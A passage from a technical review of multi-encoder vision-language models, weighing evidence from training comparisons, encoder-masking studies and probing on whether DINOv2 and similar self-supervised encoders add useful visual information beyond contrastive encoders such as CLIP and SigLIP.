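Adding DINOv2 improves counting by at most a small amount, although the localization results might suggest a clearer benefit, since a model that can separate objects should be able to count them. On TallyQA, adding DINOv2 raised the score by 2.1 points over CLIP alone and 2.2 over SigLIP alone. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP alone raised it by 2.6, although SigLIP also had larger images and more tokens. With Llama-2 7B as the language model, adding DINOv2 to SigLIP raised the score by only 0.5 points after one pass and 0.2 after longer training.

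VSR consists of true-or-false statements about where things are, such as whether a cake is at the edge of a table. The four scores in the table can't be used to compare encoders, because a model that always gave the more common answer would score about 51, and three of the four models scored exactly 51.47. With the same CLIP encoder, the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna scored 70.1, so the obstacle was the language model rather than a lack of information in CLIP's tokens. Llama-2 7B could also do the task, scoring 66.6 with CLIP, 65.1 with SigLIP, and 66.3 with SigLIP and DINOv2. After longer training, those scores were 57.8, 56.8 and 59.6. Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP helped slightly in both cases, but the combination beat CLIP only after longer training.

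Tong and colleagues built a larger test of such skills because MMVP, with its 300 questions, was too small to rank models reliably. They used the existing labels of three image collections to write multiple-choice questions, then checked each question by hand and removed or corrected the faulty ones. The result, CV-Bench, has 2,638 questions in four groups:

- 650 on spatial relations, such as whether one object is to the left or right of another.
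- 788 on counting, with wrong options close to the true number.
- 600 on depth order, where the model chooses which of two objects is closer to the camera.
- 600 on relative distance, where it chooses which of two objects is closer to a third.

Coloured boxes mark the objects when a name alone might be ambiguous. For depth order, Tong and colleagues used only pairs in which one object's farthest corner is nearer to the camera than the other's nearest corner by a set margin, so no answer depends on a small difference in depth. They report a 2D score for the first two groups and a 3D score for the other two.

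The next table compares CV-Bench and MMVP scores for different sets of encoders. ConvNeXt here is a convolutional network that the OpenCLIP project trained on images and captions, so it counts as a contrastive encoder. It comes in a large (L) and a much larger (XXL) version, both with 1,024-pixel images.

| Encoders | CV-Bench 2D | CV-Bench 3D | MMVP pairs correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 54.1 | 54.6 | 43 |
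| ConvNeXt-XXL | 53.8 | 55.1 | 52 |
| SigLIP + DINOv2 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 45 |
| CLIP + ConvNeXt-XXL | 56.3 | 59.1 | 50 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt-XXL | 58.8 | 56.6 | 48 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt-XXL + DINOv2 | 55.7 | 60.3 | 52 |
| All four | 58.5 | 60.4 | 49 |

Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP and ConvNeXt-XXL raised the 3D score by 3.8 points and lowered the 2D score by 3.1. The 3D gain is 45 of 1,200 questions, a little under twice its standard error if the two models' results are independent. The 2D loss is about as uncertain. Self-supervised features may help with depth, but CLIP and ConvNeXt-XXL scored 59.1 on the 3D questions without them. Every model did poorly on the 3D questions. Each has two options, so guessing gives 50%, and the best combination scored only about ten points higher.

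The MMVP results are surprising, given how Tong, Liu and colleagues chose the images. ConvNeXt-XXL alone got 52 pairs right, as many as the best fused model and seven more than SigLIP with DINOv2. A model with one contrastive encoder can therefore do as well on CLIP-blind pairs as a model with any of these combinations. The comparison doesn't show that training on captions is better for the visual details that distinguish these pairs, because ConvNeXt-XXL also takes larger images and has a bigger network.

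### Reading text

In Karamcheti and colleagues' runs, adding DINOv2 to CLIP lowered the TextVQA score from 49.7 to 15.7 with stretched images and from 44.5 to 15.2 with images padded to a square. Because the score dropped in both cases, a single failed training run is not the reason. Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP lowered the score by 2.7 points with stretched images and 2.6 with padded ones.

The model with DINOv2 alone scored 12.6, and one with an encoder trained only to classify ImageNet photographs scored 12.3. The fusion of CLIP and DINOv2 therefore read text hardly better than models whose encoders had learned nothing about it. Yet channel concatenation passes every number in CLIP's tokens to the connector, so whatever CLIP encodes about printed words was available. The fused model did use CLIP for other purposes, since it scored 75.9 on VQAv2 and the model with DINOv2 alone scored 66.3. The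 connector or the language model must have failed to learn to use what CLIP encodes about printed words, and Karamcheti and colleagues do not explain why. The cause could be a difference in scale between CLIP's and DINOv2's features, or the missing connector stage. Nobody has repeated the run with rescaled features.

These TextVQA scores look worse than the ones in *Eyes Wide Shut?* partly because this test is harder. It leaves out the words that LLaVA's own evaluation adds to each question from a text-recognition program. With those words included, adding DINOv2 lowered the score from 59.1 to 46.2 with CLIP and from 61.1 to 60.3 with SigLIP. The interleaved LLaVA-1.5 lost only 2.6 points, so the large drop seems specific to concatenating CLIP with DINOv2 under this training recipe.

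DINOv2 does poorly at reading text even with much more training. Tong and colleagues trained models with either DINOv2 or CLIP as the only encoder on five million instruction examples, and let the encoders' weights change. On OCRBench, a test of text recognition, DINOv2 scored 4.4 and CLIP 48.0. On the vision-centric benchmarks they scored about the same, with DINOv2 averaging 52.0 and CLIP 51.2. Tong and colleagues suspect that the reading gap comes from the encoders' training images, because web pictures with captions often contain text and the photographs used for self-supervised training seldom do. If so, a self-supervised encoder trained on images of pages and signs might not have this weakness.

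When Tong and colleagues added DINOv2 to SigLIP and ConvNeXt-XXL, scores fell on three reading benchmarks (ChartQA from 50.6 to 48.2, DocVQA from 46.5 to 45.5 and OCRBench from 38.0 to 36.9) and rose on one (TextVQA from 64.5 to 65.0). They nevertheless write that even the reading benchmarks benefit from DINOv2.

She and Wu did find better reading with DINOv2. They kept both encoders frozen and inserted small attention modules between CLIP's layers. At each of these points, CLIP's tokens act as queries on DINOv2's tokens from a similar depth, and the model adds the result to CLIP's tokens before the next layer:

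$$H'_{\text{CLIP}} = H_{\text{CLIP}} + \text{Attention}(H_{\text{CLIP}},\, H_{\text{DINOv2}})$$

The table gives their scores for CLIP alone, for interleaving and for these modules.

| Language model | Benchmark | CLIP alone | Interleaving | Attention modules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | TextVQA | 35.3 | 38.9 | 43.6 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | POPE | 81.2 | 84.9 | 85.3 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | MM-Vet, spatial questions | 16.4 | 15.9 | 21.9 |
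| Qwen2.5 0.5B | TextVQA | 17.0 | 18.6 | 21.0 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | POPE | 61.8 | 66.0 | 66.3 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | MM-Vet, spatial questions | 9.0 | 7.9 | 9.1 |

Reading improved with both methods and both language models, which contradicts the results with Vicuna. One possible reason is that the attention modules change what CLIP's later layers receive, so training can adapt CLIP to the task although its own weights stay fixed. This could help with reading even if DINOv2 contributed nothing. She and Wu could have tested this by letting the same modules attend to CLIP's own tokens. This explanation would not account for the smaller gain from interleaving, which leaves CLIP unchanged but doubles the number of tokens.

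The report is also a weak source. A footnote describes it as the final report of a university research programme, not the formal submission, and parts of the results section describe what the model "is expected" to achieve. The numbers may be sound, but they need independent replication before they can be given much weight against the larger studies.

### CLIP in DINOv2's place

The MMVP experiments did not show whether a second contrastive encoder would have helped as much as DINOv2. Karamcheti and colleagues did not try one, although CLIP and SigLIP would have been easy to concatenate because both produce 16 × 16 tokens for 224-pixel images. Tong and colleagues did try one, and the table averages their sixteen scores for each model by type of benchmark, with the MME score divided by 20 as in their own averages.

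| Encoders | General | Knowledge | Reading and charts | Vision-centric | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP + DINOv2 | 65.5 | 48.5 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 51.6 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt-XXL | 67.7 | 49.2 | 49.9 | 51.3 | 54.5 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt-XXL + DINOv2 | 67.7 | 49.1 | 48.9 | 52.4 | 54.5 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt-L + DINOv2 | 66.9 | 49.3 | 49.2 | 49.7 | 53.8 |
| SigLIP + ConvNeXt-L + CLIP | 67.7 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 49.9 | 54.5 |

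The last two rows come closest to a controlled comparison. Both models combine SigLIP and ConvNeXt-L with a third encoder, a ViT-L/14 that is CLIP in one model and DINOv2 in the other. The language model, training data and number of tokens are the same. The model with CLIP did better on general questions and on all four reading and chart benchmarks. On the vision-centric benchmarks, where DINOv2 should have had the advantage, the averages differ by 0.2 points. The model with DINOv2 got 45 MMVP pairs right, against 43 for the model with CLIP, but scored 1.6 points lower on the 3D half of CV-Bench.

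The encoders in this swap differed in resolution, which could have helped or hurt DINOv2. It started with larger images than CLIP but lost some detail when Tong and colleagues shrank its token grid. SigLIP and ConvNeXt also already capture a lot of visual information, and a third encoder of any kind has less to add than a second. With those reservations, the result is evidence that a fused model doesn't need an encoder trained without captions to do well on vision-centric questions.

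Adding DINOv2 to SigLIP and ConvNeXt-XXL did not change the overall average. The vision-centric average rose by 1.0 point and the reading average fell by 1.0. These results are hard to reconcile with the "consistent performance improvements" that Tong and colleagues describe as they add encoders. However, the overall average is a coarse measure of encoder quality. It includes four knowledge benchmarks on which scores fell by less than five points on average when they tested their models without any image, so a better encoder can hardly raise those scores.

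SigLIP with DINOv2 also averaged lower than a single contrastive encoder, ConvNeXt-XXL, which scored 52.2 with the same number of tokens. Tong and colleagues report 53.1 for SigLIP alone, which would mean that adding DINOv2 lowered the average by 1.5 points. That comparison is less reliable because SigLIP alone had 729 tokens and the pair had 576. Their text and tables also give different scores for a related SigLIP model.

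DINOv2 did better in the comparison of fusion methods by Azadani and colleagues. Pairing InternViT with DINOv2 worked better than pairing it with SigLIP or CLIP, but the lead over SigLIP shrank from 2.2 points with a shared connector to 0.2 when each encoder had its own. Most of the 2.2-point lead may therefore come from how well the two encoders' tokens suited one connector, rather than from visual information that only DINOv2 has.

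Another alternative to combining encoders is to keep training a single one. When Tong and colleagues unfroze SigLIP during instruction training, its average score reached 55.3, above the 54.7 of their concatenation of all four encoders. It also got 57 MMVP pairs right, compared with 49 for the concatenation. But when Karamcheti and colleagues unfroze CLIP, accuracy fell from 64.1 to 42.6 on RefCOCO and from 77.1 to 73.5 on VQAv2. Even when they pre-trained the connector first, unfreezing lowered RefCOCO accuracy from 60.5 to 19.2. Neither study explains why the results differ. Unfreezing an encoder adds computation only during training, whereas a second encoder also adds it afterwards.

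### DINOv3 and the earlier layers

Deria and colleagues built CoME-VL to see whether a newer pair of encoders would improve localization and counting. Most vision-language models read tokens from only one of an encoder's last layers. CoME-VL collects them from many:

1. SigLIP2 processes the image at 384 pixels and gives 24 × 24 tokens. DINOv3 processes it at 224 pixels and gives 14 × 14.
2. The model keeps the output of all 27 SigLIP2 layers and of the later DINOv3 layers, numbered 10 to 23.
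3. It multiplies each layer's tokens by a learned matrix and adds up the layers of each encoder, with learned weights.
4. SigLIP2's combined tokens act as queries and collect information from DINOv3's.
5. The model adds the result to SigLIP2's tokens and passes them to the connector.

With $Z_l$ for the normalised tokens of layer $l$, $Q_l$ for its matrix and $w_l$ for its weight, the last three steps are

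$$V = \sum_l w_l\, Q_l Z_l, \qquad V_{\text{fused}} = V_{\text{SigLIP2}} + \tanh(\gamma)\,\text{Attention}(V_{\text{SigLIP2}},\, V_{\text{DINOv3}})$$

The number $\gamma$ starts at zero, so the language model at first receives only SigLIP2's features. During training, $\gamma$ changes to mix in DINOv3's features to the extent that they help. The queries come from SigLIP2, so adding DINOv3 does not increase the number of tokens.

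The two grids have different sizes, so the attention step needs to know which tokens cover the same part of the picture. Deria and colleagues use rotary position embeddings, which turn each query $q$ and key $k$ by an angle that depends on its position. If $R_p$ is the rotation for position $p$, then

$$(R_p\, q)\cdot(R_{p'}\, k) = q \cdot (R_{p'-p}\, k)$$

The similarity between a query and a key therefore depends on the distance between them, not on where they are in the picture. The model can learn to favour DINOv3 tokens from nearby positions.

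Each $Q_l$ is an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the lengths and angles of vectors if its output is at least as wide as its input. Deria and colleagues say this reduces redundancy between layers, but the constraint applies to each matrix separately, so two layers can still contribute the same features. Their tests of the separate components show a further gain from the constraint, which may help for other reasons, such as more stable training.

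The next table shows accuracy on PixMo's chart questions, counting questions and pointing task. In the pointing task, the model gives an object's coordinates and has to be within three pixels. All rows except the first are versions of CoME-VL that use different layers.

| SigLIP2 layers | DINOv3 layers | Charts | Counting | Pointing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Molmo baseline | None | 52.4 | 83.3 | 53.8 |
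| 22–27 | 0–9 | 55.0 | 84.2 | 52.4 |
| 22–27 | 10–23 | 56.1 | 87.2 | 57.0 |
| 0–22 | 0–9 | 56.2 | 87.0 | 56.7 |
| 0–22 | 10–23 | 56.9 | 87.7 | 57.2 |
| All | 10–23 | 57.2 | 87.8 | 58.6 |

The full CoME-VL model from Deria and colleagues beat Molmo by 4.5 points on counting and 4.8 on pointing. It also did better on charts, diagrams and tables, whereas most earlier fused models did not improve on tasks that involve reading. The time per image rose from 1.26 to 1.52 seconds. But CoME-VL also has new ways of combining layers and its own training run, and it updates SigLIP2's weights. The main results don't include an otherwise identical model with only SigLIP2, so the gain over Molmo can't be credited to DINOv3.

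Replacing DINOv3 with its predecessors gives a better idea of its contribution. Counting accuracy rose from 85.9 with the original DINO to 86.1 with DINOv2 and 87.8 with DINOv3, and chart accuracy rose from 54.2 to 55.7 and then 57.2. These increases suggest that the model uses the DINO features and that their quality matters. Even with the original DINO, from 2021, the model beat Molmo by 2.6 points on counting, and that part of the gain may have come from the other changes.

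On RefCOCO, CoME-VL scored 92.6, compared with 91.7 for COMM, a 2023 model that concatenates CLIP and DINO features, and 89.4 for Qwen-VL. These differences are smaller than those in Karamcheti and colleagues' experiments, and the three models differ in many ways besides their encoders. Molmo's RefCOCO score of 0.1 is not a useful baseline, because Molmo points at objects and does not natively produce boxes. Karamcheti and colleagues tested combined encoders on tasks of this kind in 2024, with a proper baseline, although Deria and colleagues write that nobody had tested earlier combinations this way.

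In CoME-VL, switching from early to late DINOv3 layers raises pointing accuracy by 4.5 points when the model reads only SigLIP2's last layers, but by only 0.5 when it reads SigLIP2's layers 0 to 22. For counting, the gains are 3.0 and 0.7. CoME-VL does not discuss this result. SigLIP2's earlier layers and DINOv3's later ones seem to supply much of the same information about where things are, so a model that has one set gains little from the other.

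Each of these scores comes from a single training run, and every version contains some DINOv3 layers. Still, the scores raise the possibility that contrastive encoders already capture the spatial detail that fusion adds, but that it is lost when models use only features from the end of the network. Training CoME-VL with all 27 SigLIP2 layers and no DINOv3 would test this directly.

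## What happens when an encoder is switched off in a trained model

Switching off DINOv2 in a trained model usually lowers vision-centric scores by a few points, though in one model it raised them slightly. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on eight released models in *Investigating Redundancy in Multimodal Large Language Models with Multiple Vision Encoders* and concluded that extra encoders are often redundant. The results show that these models depend on DINOv2 much less than on their most important encoder. They are weaker evidence that DINOv2 adds nothing, because switching off an encoder gives the model inputs it never received in training, and because the tests leave out locating objects, the one task on which DINOv2 clearly helped in the training comparisons.

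### Masking one encoder at a time

Encoder masking replaces one encoder's output with zeros or a mean value and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. The same trained model is tested with and without the encoder, so differences between training runs cannot affect the comparison. Wang and colleagues used zeros for their main results and had the models generate answers without random sampling.

They masked every possible subset of encoders, which gives 16 versions of a four-encoder model, and ran each version on 15 benchmarks. The benchmarks fall into the four groups that Tong and colleagues used for Cambrian-1: general questions, knowledge, text and charts, and vision-centric tests. The vision-centric score is the average of the scores on CV-Bench, MMVP and RealWorldQA.

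To express what an encoder contributes, Wang and colleagues use the conditional utilization rate (CUR), the share of a model's accuracy that is lost when one encoder is masked. If $A$ is the accuracy of the intact model and $A_{-i}$ its accuracy with encoder $i$ masked, then

$$u_i = \frac{A - A_{-i}}{A}$$

A CUR near zero means that the model does about as well without the encoder, and a negative CUR means that it does better.

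Four of the eight models contain DINOv2. One is I-MoF 13B, the interleaved model from *Eyes Wide Shut?*, and the other three are versions of Cambrian-1 with language models of different sizes. The table gives their vision-centric scores.

| Model | Intact | CLIP masked | SigLIP masked | ConvNeXt masked | DINOv2 masked | All masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-MoF 13B | 59.70 | 43.53 | not used | not used | 57.44 | 49.26 |
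| Cambrian-1 3B | 64.57 | 62.93 | 62.88 | 57.48 | 60.57 | 45.88 |
| Cambrian-1 8B | 56.65 | 53.47 | 65.80 | 55.84 | 57.43 | 35.83 |
| Cambrian-1 13B | 65.21 | 64.96 | 64.21 | 56.95 | 62.70 | 41.06 |

For I-MoF, DINOv2's CUR is (59.70 − 57.44) / 59.70, or about 4%, and CLIP's is (59.70 − 43.53) / 59.70, or about 27%. DINOv2's CUR in the Cambrian-1 models is 6%, −1% and 4%.

These percentages understate how useful DINOv2 is. Many of the questions are multiple choice, so I-MoF still scored 49.26 with both encoders masked, and only the remaining 10.4 points of its normal score can come from the image. DINOv2's 2.3 points are 22% of that. The same calculation gives 21% for Cambrian-1 3B and 10% for the 13B version. In both Cambrian-1 models, masking DINOv2 lowered the score more than masking CLIP or SigLIP, but less than masking ConvNeXt. Wang and colleagues do not discuss this ranking.

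### Encoders that cover for each other

CUR measures what an encoder adds when all the others are present. If two encoders supply exactly the same detail, masking either one alone doesn't change performance, so both have a CUR of zero, even if the model fails completely when both are masked.

In Cambrian-1 13B, masking CLIP alone lowers the vision-centric score by 0.3 points, SigLIP alone by 1.0 and DINOv2 alone by 2.5, a total of 3.8. Masking all three together lowers it by 10.0. Wang and colleagues published the scores for every subset of encoders, so readers can calculate how much masking DINOv2 lowers the score when other encoders are already off. A negative drop means that the score rose.

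| Encoders already masked | Cambrian-1 3B | Cambrian-1 8B | Cambrian-1 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | −0.8 | 2.5 |
| CLIP | 5.7 | −9.8 | 2.1 |
| SigLIP | 4.6 | 10.2 | 2.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 4.8 | −1.1 | 4.7 |
| CLIP and SigLIP | 8.8 | −5.6 | 6.7 |
| CLIP and ConvNeXt | 5.6 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| SigLIP and ConvNeXt | 3.1 | 8.1 | 3.6 |
| All three | 2.6 | 2.5 | 1.6 |

In the 3B and 13B models, masking DINOv2 always lowers performance, and the drop is largest when ConvNeXt is the only other encoder left. CLIP and SigLIP therefore seem to provide some of the same information as DINOv2. This agrees with the training comparison, in which using CLIP instead of DINOv2 as a third encoder hardly changed the vision-centric average.

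However, DINOv2 adds only 2.6 points in the 3B model and 1.6 in the 13B model when it is the only active encoder, compared with 8.8 and 6.7 when ConvNeXt is also active. These results fit the earlier suggestion by Karamcheti and colleagues that one kind of encoder supplies meaning and the other supplies spatial detail.

The 8B model shows no such pattern. Masking DINOv2 lowers its score by 10.2 points if SigLIP is already off and raises it by 9.8 if CLIP is off.

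### The encoder that seemed to do harm

Masking SigLIP in Cambrian-1 8B raised the model's vision-centric score from 56.65 to 65.80, a 16% improvement. Wang and colleagues think SigLIP probably introduces conflicting signals that the fusion mechanism cannot resolve.

But masking CLIP and DINOv2 while leaving SigLIP on raised the score to 63.24, so the model can do well with SigLIP active. The intact model's score is the odd one, because it is 7.9 points below that of the 3B version, which has a smaller language model, while the score with SigLIP masked is about the same as those of the intact 3B and 13B models. The intact 8B model may have often answered one of the three benchmarks in a form that the scoring program did not accept, and some changes to its input may have happened to correct this. Separate scores for CV-Bench, MMVP and RealWorldQA would help to check this, but Wang and colleagues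 published only the average. Until someone checks, the 16% gain from masking SigLIP is poor evidence that SigLIP harms vision, and the 8B model's slightly negative CUR for DINOv2 is equally doubtful.

### Reading and the information gap

Reading text and charts depends much more on a single encoder, ConvNeXt. With ConvNeXt masked, the text-and-chart score fell from 60.60 to 18.16 in Cambrian-1 3B, from 70.08 to 17.53 in the 8B model and from 69.99 to 15.72 in the 13B model. On general questions, the 8B model lost less than a point with ConvNeXt masked. Masking DINOv2 lowered the text-and-chart score by only 3.0 points in the 3B model, 1.3 in the 8B and 0.9 in the 13B. ConvNeXt takes the largest images of the four encoders, which may be why the models rely on it for small text.

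To measure how unevenly a model uses its encoders, Wang and colleagues define the information gap as the difference between the highest and lowest CUR:

$$\Delta_{\text{gap}} = \max_i u_i - \min_j u_j$$

The gap measures imbalance between the encoders, not redundancy, although a large gap has been treated as a sign of redundancy. DeepSeek-VL 7B, which combines SigLIP with SAM, has an overall gap of only 1.15%. Masking either encoder lowers its accuracy by about a fifth and its text-and-chart score by nearly half, so neither is redundant. A model with two identical encoders would have a gap of zero, even though one of them would be entirely redundant.

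The same problem affects Wang and colleagues' conclusion about model size. The overall gap in Cambrian-1 grows from 22% with the 3B language model to 28% with the 13B one, and they infer that redundancy increases with scale. Most of the growth comes from ConvNeXt, whose CUR rises from 24% to 30%. The larger model relies more on its most important encoder, which would widen the gap even if the other encoders remained just as useful.

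### What zeros do to a model

When DINOv2's output is all zeros, the language model does not receive a blank. In the interleaved model, DINOv2's tokens pass through their own two-layer connector, which adds learned offsets $b_1$ and $b_2$. With $\phi$ for the nonlinear function between the layers, a token of zeros becomes

$$W_2\,\phi(W_1 \cdot 0 + b_1) + b_2 = W_2\,\phi(b_1) + b_2$$

This vector is the same for every patch and every image, so the language model receives hundreds of copies of one token, placed between CLIP's normal tokens. That token probably never appeared in training.

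Cambrian-1 combines its encoders by attention, which creates a different problem. A query's similarity to a token of zeros is zero, and the attention formula turns a similarity of zero into a positive weight. With one token from each of two encoders, the masked encoder's token might still receive half the weight while contributing nothing, so the combined token would have half its usual length. Such distortions, rather than missing visual information, may cause some of the lost accuracy.

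The scores show signs of this. I-MoF did worse on the vision-centric tests with only CLIP masked (43.53) than with both encoders masked (49.26). If masking only removed information, a model that still received DINOv2's features should do at least as well as one that received none. The gap is larger in Eagle-X4 8B Plus, which has four encoders but not DINOv2. With only its main encoder, EVA-02, masked, it scored 10.99 on general questions and 27.03 on knowledge, compared with 25.60 and 44.54 with all four masked. Masking EVA-02 disrupted every kind of task in this model, although Wang and colleagues cite the encoder's CUR of 93% on text and charts as evidence of specialization.

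Wu, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2022) introduced CUR in *Characterizing and Overcoming the Greedy Nature of Learning* for networks with two kinds of input, such as colour video and depth. They cut off one input by replacing its features with their average over the training set, rather than with zeros. Like zeros, the average carries no information about the particular example, but its size is closer to what the network normally receives.

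To check their choice of masking with zeros, Wang and colleagues also masked with mean values in Eagle-X4 8B Plus. The table gives the scores on MMVP and TextVQA.

| Encoders left on | MMVP, zeros | MMVP, means | TextVQA, zeros | TextVQA, means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 71.00 | 71.00 | 66.29 | 66.29 |
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt, Pix2Struct | 70.67 | 70.00 | 66.15 | 65.90 |
| EVA-02, ConvNeXt | 70.67 | 69.00 | 65.91 | 65.86 |
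| EVA-02 | 66.00 | 69.00 | 10.67 | 65.96 |

The choice between zeros and means makes little difference with one or two encoders masked, although means lower the MMVP score slightly more. With three masked, the difference is very large. Replacing ConvNeXt's features with zeros left the model almost unable to read text, while replacing them with means caused no loss.

Wang and colleagues take the second result as a sign of how redundant the other encoders are, and describe zeros as the stricter test. But the two results conflict on whether this model needs ConvNeXt to read text. Either it doesn't, and performance collapsed with zeros because the input was unfamiliar, or it does, and the mean values must have preserved some information about the text. Wang and colleagues don't explain whether their "element-wise mean" was taken over images or within one image. An average over the training set,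 as in Wu and colleagues' definition, would rule out the second explanation.

A model trained with some encoders missing mostly avoids this difficulty. Kar and colleagues hid encoders at random while pre-training BRAVE. When they later removed encoders from the finished model, its performance declined only gradually for the first two removals on both tasks they tested. They concluded that the encoders are partly redundant, and unfamiliar input is less likely to have distorted this result. However, the result concerns groups of encoders and does not isolate DINOv2's contribution.

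### Doubts about the interleaved model

I-MoF should provide the best evidence about CLIP and DINOv2, since it is the only model in the study that combines just those two, but something seems to have gone wrong in its evaluation. Even with both encoders on, it averaged only 4.3 on the four text-and-chart benchmarks. TextVQA is one of the four, so its TextVQA score cannot have been higher than 17.3, whereas *Eyes Wide Shut?* reports 58.7.

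I-MoF scored very low on TextVQA and averaged only 47.9 on general questions, the lowest of the eight models by more than 18 points. A mistake in loading the model or formatting the questions would explain both results. The low TextVQA score alone is possible without such a mistake, since Karamcheti and colleagues' model combining CLIP and DINOv2 by concatenation also scored poorly on reading text without a text-recognition program.

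The low baseline also makes some of the percentages meaningless. On text and charts, I-MoF has an information gap of 81%, one of the largest in the study, because masking CLIP lowered its score from 4.3 to 0.8.

Even if the vision-centric scores are sound, an average over three benchmarks can hide a large effect on one of them. Masking DINOv2 lowered I-MoF's average by 2.26 points. That could reflect a 6.8-point drop on MMVP alone, about 20 of its 300 questions, or no change on MMVP if the loss came from CV-Bench. MMVP's questions were selected in a way that favours DINOv2, so its separate score would be the most informative.

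Wang and colleagues list separate MMVP scores only for Eagle-X4, which does not include DINOv2. A score of 71.00% would be 106.5 of 150 pairs, so they seem to count single questions instead of pairs. Guessing would then score 50% instead of 25%, so the scores cannot be compared with those in *Eyes Wide Shut?*.

### Retraining without the masked encoders

Another way to test whether an encoder is redundant is to retrain the model without it. Wang and colleagues did this for Eagle-X5 7B, which combines EVA-02, ConvNeXt, Pix2Struct, CLIP and SAM. They followed the official training recipe with fewer encoders and compared the results with those from masking. The scores are averages over all four groups.

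| Encoders kept | Masked | Retrained |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 64.93 (nothing masked) | not listed separately |
| All except SAM | 64.69 | 62.06 |
| EVA-02 and ConvNeXt | 62.48 | 60.95 |
| EVA-02 | 46.45 | 51.57 |

The two-encoder model kept 94% of the original's accuracy and took about a third less time to train, which is a practical reason to use fewer encoders. The masked version of the original, with the same two encoders active, also answered about 20% faster when generating a single token. Retraining with EVA-02 alone recovered five points, which confirms that replacing the other encoders' features with zeros can make the remaining encoders look worse than they are.

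The other rows are harder to interpret. Masking SAM lowered the score by 0.2 points, while retraining without it lowered the score by 2.9. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with more encoders may give a model slightly more knowledge, but the difference could also come from the training run itself. They report the same five-encoder score in both tests, so it seems to come from the released weights, and they give no score for a five-encoder model they trained themselves. On knowledge, the retrained model with four encoders unexpectedly scored lower than the one with two (49.25 against 52.37). With a gap that large between single runs, the overall loss of 2.9 points is hard to attribute to SAM.

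None of these models contains DINOv2. The corresponding control for CLIP and DINOv2 would be to train the interleaved model and a CLIP-only model on the same data, then compare the interleaved model, the same model with DINOv2 masked, and the CLIP-only model on MMVP.

### How a useful encoder can look dispensable

Masking and training comparisons measure different things. Let $P$ be the score of a model trained with both encoders, $M$ the score of the same model with the second encoder masked, and $S$ the score of a model trained with the first encoder alone. The gain in a training comparison is

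$$P - S = (P - M) + (M - S)$$

Masking measures only $P - M$. It doesn't measure $M - S$, the advantage that the masked model retains over one that never had the second encoder. Eagle-X5 scored 4.0 points higher than a model retrained with only EVA-02 and ConvNeXt, but masking its other three encoders lowered its score by only 2.5 points. The remaining 1.5 points are $M - S$.

That term can have several causes. The fused model may have had a better training run or slightly different data. With interleaving, it also has extra tokens, which stay in the sequence when their content is masked, and the language model may still use those positions for computation. Finally, the second encoder may have helped the language model learn a task during training that it can then perform with the first encoder's features alone. Only in this last case do the second encoder's visual features contribute to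 the term.

A low CUR can also mean that the model never learned to use an encoder properly. Wu and colleagues proposed that a network with two inputs comes to rely on the one it learns from faster and stops learning from the other. In a network they trained to recognise hand gestures, depth had a CUR of 63% and colour video 1%. When they adjusted training so that the network learned from both inputs at more similar speeds, its accuracy on new examples improved, so the neglected input contained useful information.

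Because CLIP was already trained with text, a fused model could learn to make little use of DINOv2 in the same way. Wu and colleagues did not study frozen image encoders, so this is only an analogy, but fused encoders can behave similarly. In *ToVE* (2025), a small network called the gate sets the weight given to each of several encoders. Without a penalty for uneven use, the gate soon gave most of the weight to one encoder, EVA, and the results were similar to using EVA alone. Adding the penalty improved the model's image captions.

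The share of attention an encoder's tokens receive is not a reliable guide to the encoder's value either. In *MouSi*, Fan, Ji and colleagues (2024) trained models on LLaVA-1.5's data with different sets of encoders. Adding DINOv2 to CLIP raised the average over nine benchmarks from 63.2 to 64.7, a larger gain than adding ConvNeXt produced. But in a model that combined CLIP and DINOv2 with the document encoder LayoutLMv3, DINOv2's tokens received only 2.8% of the attention from the answers, compared with 11.1% for CLIP's and 0.1% for LayoutLMv3's.

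Fan and colleagues then masked each encoder while the model answered two questions about dogs. The model correctly answered where a dog was with any one encoder masked. It needed all three to answer how many dogs there were and what colours they had, including the encoder that received almost no attention. Two questions are far too few to estimate how often this happens, but they illustrate how an encoder can make no difference to most answers and still be needed for a few.

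*Lit Up but Not Needed* (2026) found the opposite in vision-language models whose language model routes each token to a few of many experts, much as MoCHA's connectors do. In Qwen3-VL, 727 experts that handle informative parts of the image were dispensable. In every model tested, reading text was the only ability that depended on the experts' processing of image tokens.

The choice of benchmarks may matter more than any of this. None of the 15 benchmarks tests object location, and in the training comparisons, adding DINOv2 had helped little on most general questions, so masking it had little benefit to remove. Masking DINOv2 in one of Karamcheti and colleagues' fused models and measuring accuracy on RefCOCO would show whether the model uses DINOv2's features to place the box. If accuracy stayed near 74%, the gain would have to come from some other effect of training with two encoders.

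## Whether the visual information reaches the answer

Masking an encoder shows what a finished model loses without it, but cannot explain why the model gets some questions wrong with every encoder on. Probing can help explain these errors. A probe is a fixed rule or a small trained network that reads an answer directly from an encoder's features. If the probe succeeds where the full model fails, the features contain the information, but the connector or the language model does not use it. Researchers have repeatedly found this pattern on tests of depth and of matching points between pictures, with both DINOv2 and contrastive encoders. Adding another encoder therefore cannot fully fix these failures.

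### The same encoder with and without a language model

*Hidden in plain sight* (Fu, Bonnen and colleagues, 2025) used models that Karamcheti and colleagues had trained with different encoders: DINOv2, CLIP, SigLIP and a vision transformer trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The encoders stayed frozen during that training, so each model contains exactly the same encoder that Fu and colleagues tested on its own.

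Three of their six tasks involve matching points. One picture has a marked point, and a second picture has four points labelled A to D. In semantic correspondence, the right answer is the same part on another object of the same kind, such as the left leg of a different animal. In low-level matching, it is the same spot in the same scene under different light or from another viewpoint. In object affordance, it is a part with the same function, such as a handle, possibly on a different kind of object. To get an answer from an encoder alone, Fu and colleagues compared the patch token at the marked point, $t_{\text{ref}}$, with the tokens at the four candidates:

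$$\text{answer} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} \cos(t_{\text{ref}},\, t_k)$$

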